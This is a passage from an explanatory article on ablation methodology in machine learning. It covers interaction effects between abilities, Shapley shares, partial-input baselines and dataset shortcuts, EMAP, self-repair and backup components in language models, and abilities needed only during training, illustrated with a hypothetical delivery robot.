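Published results include both patterns. For Thomason and colleagues' models on the IQUAD V1 questions about simulated rooms, the interaction between the question and the map of objects is 88.3 − 41.7 − 43.5 + 41.7 = +44.8, which is clear synergy. For their Room-to-Room agent, trained with student forcing and tested in familiar buildings, the interaction between vision and instructions is 38.6 − 30.6 − 15.4 + 4.1 = −3.3, so the two contributed almost separately.

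The blind versions should either all be retrained or all be disabled. Suppose the robot in the first building freezes when its camera is taped over, and then succeeds in 5% of deliveries with or without its memory. Disabling the abilities without retraining gives 65 − 60 − 5 + 5 = +5, so the results no longer show the redundancy.

An interaction is also harder to estimate than a single gap, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 separate deliveries per version, the 95% interval around −45 runs from about −62 to −28. An interaction of −10 would be impossible to tell from zero.

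### What a Shapley share averages

Researchers often want to divide the total benefit among the abilities. One method is the Shapley share, which imagines adding the abilities one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds when its turn comes. In the first building there are two orders:

- Sight first: sight adds 55 points, then memory adds 5.
- Memory first: memory adds 50 points, then sight adds 10.

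Sight's share is (55 + 10) / 2 = 32.5 and memory's is (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5. In the second building, whichever ability comes first adds nothing and the other adds 60, so each gets 30. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses these shares to divide rewards among language-model agents and describes an agent's share as the value it adds to all the teams it could join.

The shares always add up to the total benefit, here 60 points, while the losses from removing each ability separately usually don't. With two abilities, a share equals what the ability adds on its own plus half the interaction. Sight therefore gets nearly the same share in both buildings, 55 − 22.5 = 32.5 points in the first and 0 + 30 = 30 in the second, although the abilities interact in opposite ways. Someone deciding whether to repair a broken camera needs to know that the robot loses 10 points without sight in the first building and 60 in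 the second, and the shares don't show this.

The number of versions to test doubles with each added ability. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) needed 16 combinations to cover four modules of a language-model agent: planning, reasoning, action execution and reflection. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components. On GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics problems, the components' shares were +19.4 points for tool use, +6.5 for reflection, +2.3 for reasoning, +1.5 for memory and −5.7 for planning.

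The best combination in that test was tool use, reasoning and reflection, which scored 43%. Adding memory lowered the score to 42%, and adding planning, the fifth component, lowered it to 24%. Removing planning from the complete agent thus raised its accuracy by 18 points, about three times the size of planning's share. The two figures are consistent because the share also averages over combinations in which planning did less harm. The scores are rough because the test had only 100 questions, but the 95% intervals for 42% and 24% barely overlap.

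### Shortcuts that need both parts of the input

Synergy is also why a failed baseline can't rule out shortcuts. A model that receives only one part of the input will miss any shortcut that depends on both parts.

Feng and colleagues built such a shortcut into SNLI, the dataset in which a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the combination gave away the label:

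| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. In an extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can then do no better than chance, while a model given both can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

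They then looked for a similar problem in the real dataset. A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. This gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one of those examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because the training data contains many captions about children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to a person. That label may be slightly too strict, since people tend to smile at cameras, but the word is far from enough to show that this boy wasn't crying.

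The same problem affects tests built by filtering out whatever a baseline can solve. SWAG is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of simple models, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, which saw the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suspect that this kind of filtering can produce a dataset just hard enough to defeat the baselines used in the filter.

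When a baseline fails, it is useful to also test the blind agent with a crude fragment of the missing input, as Feng and colleagues did with one noun. For a robot, the fragment could be the average brightness of each camera image. If that number raised the blind robot's success rate from 20% to 60%, the full agent might also be succeeding without recognising any objects.

### A shortcut can exist without being used

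A blind baseline's success doesn't show that the full agent relies on the same shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used SNLI to test whether full models rely on the baseline's shortcut. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, then edited the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, and the edited premise had the ox carrying her through the Sahara.

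A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and score near zero on these examples. The full model, RoBERTa, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. On another 300 from a related task, in which a third sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely, it was right on 75–76%. So the full model did use the premise, even though a model trained only on hypotheses reached 70% accuracy on the ordinary test.

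The title's "but they don't" is still too strong. RoBERTa did worse on the edited examples than on the ordinary SNLI test, where it scored 91%, perhaps partly because the hypothesis biased it towards the old answer. When the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 (42%) right.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of a random example, which almost always leaves two unrelated pieces of text. They then counted how often the replacement changed a model's answer when the model had found a relation between the original pieces.

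The results depended heavily on the dataset, and a strong partial-input baseline was a poor guide to what the full model relied on. On MNLI, another collection of premises and hypotheses, the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. Full models changed their answers in only 47–82% of cases, so they often seemed to rely on the hypothesis. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat always guessing the most common answer by 32–71 points, yet full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

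This test is easier to pass than one using hand-edited examples. Random sentences rarely share many words, so a model that only counted shared words would change its answer and pass. Training can also target the test directly. After Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired examples to the training data for T5-large, the share of changed answers on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

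*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a language model, the judge, reads a failed agent's log to find the step that went wrong. In 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, the benchmark's creators had inserted an error at one step, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped there. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. This is the clearest demonstration because some models used that shortcut and others didn't.

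GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8%, so it was evidently not using this rule. Four judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the cue but left the error in place. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points, while the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99. A classifier that read each step separately, and therefore couldn't tell where the reasoning stopped, lost 9 points. The extra text alone probably explains little of the larger losses.

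Schlegel and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models did badly once the cues were gone, so a successful baseline is still a good reason to investigate whether the full model relies on them. Researchers can test this by changing either the cue or the part of the input that the baseline lacks and then running the full model, as was done when researchers swapped robots' instructions.

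### Does a model combine its inputs?

A model can use two inputs without using one to interpret the other. A classifier that judges whether a social-media post is cheerful might score the caption and the photograph separately, then add the scores. It would do better with both inputs than with either alone, but it couldn't recognise a sarcastic caption whose meaning depends on the photograph.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a way to test for this without training a second model. They take a trained model's scores and find the closest approximation of the form

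f(t, v) ≈ (a score for the text t) + (a score for the image v)

For N examples, their method, called EMAP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on all N² pairs of a text and an image, including mismatched ones.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add its text average and its image average, then subtract the average over all pairs.
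5. Measure the accuracy of these new scores.

Suppose a model judges whether captions match photographs. Given two captions and two photographs, it scores each matching pair +2 and each mismatched pair −2. Each pair's new score is its caption's average plus its photograph's average, minus the overall average. All these averages are zero, so every new score is zero and the model can only guess. Now suppose the model judges cheerfulness instead. It gives "lovely weather" +3 with a sunny photograph and +1 with a stormy one, and it gives "awful weather" −1 and −3. The caption averages are +2 and −2, the photograph averages are +1 and −1, and the overall average is 0. The new scores are +3, +1, −1 and −3, the same as the original scores, so this model was only adding a contribution from the caption to one from the photograph.

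These are some of the accuracies Hessel and Lee report, in percent:

| Task | Best model | After EMAP | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task that requires combining inputs | 99.6 | 49.4 | 50 (chance) |
| VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 64.2 | 64.1 | 50.0 |

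EMAP sharply reduced accuracy on the first three tasks, which their designers balanced to require both inputs, but hardly changed it on six of seven tasks built from social-media posts. On the Twitter task, the best model had beaten a simple additive one by almost 5 points. Nearly all of that lead remained under EMAP, so the better model must have been getting more out of each input separately, although researchers would normally credit such a lead to combining text and images.

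Hessel and Lee recommend reporting the EMAP score next to a constant answer, the best single-input models, the best additive model and the best model of any kind. They also caution that the result describes one model on one dataset. The posts may contain sarcasm and other meanings that depend on combining the inputs, which the models of the time had too little data to learn.

A model can need both inputs even if it only adds their scores. Suppose a robot should cross a road only if the light is green and the instruction is "go", and that all four combinations of light and instruction are equally common. It can give one point for a green light and one for "go", and cross when the total is 2, so EMAP would leave its 100% accuracy unchanged. With only the light, only the instruction or neither, its best possible accuracy is 75%, which it can get by never crossing. The interaction between the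 abilities is therefore 100 − 75 − 75 + 75 = +25 points, even though the robot only adds two scores. EMAP tests how a model calculates its answer, so it can't replace the four-version design.

Like shuffling, EMAP relies on unnatural pairs of inputs. For an agent, researchers would have to apply it to individual recorded decisions, scoring each possible action for every pairing of image and instruction.

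### When the retrained agent follows a different strategy

Each retrained baseline is a new agent, and testing all four versions doesn't solve this problem. Elazar and colleagues point out that training a model on part of the input can show that this part predicts the answer, but not how the full model uses it. A retrained agent may also differ from the full agent in its whole way of behaving, as with the blind navigators that followed walls and depended on a long memory.

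Suppose the sighted robot crosses the lobby directly and completes 80% of its deliveries, while a retrained blind robot follows the walls and completes 70%. The 10-point gap is the difference between these two strategies in a building with plenty of walls. In an open-plan office, the sighted robot might still complete 78% and the blind one only 25%, a gap of 53 points. Because the gap depends on the building, neither figure measures the value of sight in general.

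The gap can be negative if the extra ability leads agents to a strategy that is harder to learn. That may be why groups that could identify their opponents sometimes cooperated less than groups that could not.

Researchers can detect a change of strategy by comparing the two agents' routes, identifying what the blind agent's route depends on, and testing both agents without it. If the gap grows substantially, the original gap depended on the blind agent's substitute strategy. Training new blind agents in the open-plan office would also be useful, because they might find another way to deliver parcels.

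### When the rest of the network compensates

Disabling an ability leaves an agent's weights unchanged, but its network can still respond to the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how each later layer's contribution to the answer changed.

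"The Hydra Effect" found that when certain attention layers, which carry information between words, were disabled, a later attention layer contributed more. The paper compares this to the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less when that answer had weaker support. In the middle of the network, where these two responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

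Suppose a layer adds 10 to the score for "baseball". If everything else in the network stayed fixed, disabling the layer would lower the score by 10, which is the layer's direct effect. If later layers respond by restoring 7, the score falls by only 3, which is the total effect that a disabled gap measures.

The gap is the right measure for predicting how well a robot will do with a broken camera, because the robot will also benefit if its other abilities compensate. It misleads researchers who take a small gap as evidence that the robot makes little use of its camera when the camera works.

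Some compensation is purely arithmetical. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. If two contributions of sizes 3 and 4 point in perpendicular directions, their combined size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 reduces the second to 4 / 5 = 0.8. Without the first, the combined size is 4 and the second becomes 4 / 4 = 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that rescaling amplified the remaining signal on 91% of the words and word fragments it examined when a component's output was replaced with its output on another input, and on all of them when the output was replaced with zero. The amount of compensation can therefore depend on how researchers remove the component.

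Researchers can expose compensation by also disabling the possible backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads, small units within the attention layers, normally supply the name. Disabling them changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

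Researchers can find such backups by measuring how much more a component matters once the main ones are removed. In the first building, removing memory lowers performance by 5 points when the robot can see and by 60 − 10 = 50 points when it can't. The increase of 45 points is the earlier interaction with its sign reversed. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. A backup that is inactive in the intact network can be indistinguishable from a useless component until researchers disable whatever it replaces.

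A second experiment disables the main component while holding the suspected backups at their original activations, so they can't respond to the loss. In the same study, this sharply lowered the model's preference for the right name, which confirms that the backups' response had been sustaining it. The experiment is harder to run on an agent, because a changed action leads to different observations and the original activations no longer fit the situation, so it works best on single recorded decisions.

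Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that many were already opposing the removed component, and that removal simply gives them less to oppose. According to this account, a component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is again the main component's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and γ is a fixed number. A hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 normally, +1 when the signal is absent and +4 when it is reversed. A test that removes the whole signal would make the component look like a backup that had just switched on.

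The researchers removed the signal in stages to tell these accounts apart. A switch would leave the contribution unchanged until some threshold, whereas the formula predicts a steady change. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

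That is good evidence of a standing response in those components. But the researchers chose them because their weights favour or suppress words for "true" and "false", so other tasks may also involve backups that switch on. For a robot, the equivalent experiment would blend each camera image with more and more grey and measure whether the other inputs gained influence gradually or suddenly.

### When an ability is needed only for learning

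An ability may be essential during training but nearly useless afterwards. For example, a robot might use its camera to learn a building's layout, then steer mostly by wheel rotations. The retrained gap for the camera would be large, but it would be wrong to conclude that the trained robot depends on what it sees.

Taping over the lens is an imperfect check, because the black images may themselves disrupt the robot. A better experiment adds a third agent, which trains with the camera at first and then continues training as the images fade to grey. Suppose that all three agents get the same total amount of training and score as follows:

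| Agent | Deliveries completed |
|---|---|
| Camera throughout | 80% |
| Camera early in training, then none | 77% |
| No camera at any time | 60% |

The retrained gap of 20 points now splits into two parts. The 3 points between the first two agents measure the camera's contribution after training, and the 17 points between the last two measure its contribution to learning. If the blind agent's score is still rising when training ends, researchers should also train all three agents for longer, because sight may only have sped up learning.

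The StarCraft agents that acted only from the clock were trained by an algorithm that had information about the battle. Their victories therefore don't show that a team could have learned to win without that information. Testing this would require withholding it from the training algorithm as well.

The arm-position reading in Chen and colleagues' robot policy may be another example, since they suggest it mainly made the right movements easier to learn. They could check this by training a policy with the reading, gradually withdrawing it, and then repeating the grasping tests. If the policy still grasped objects almost as reliably as before, the reading would have helped mainly during training.
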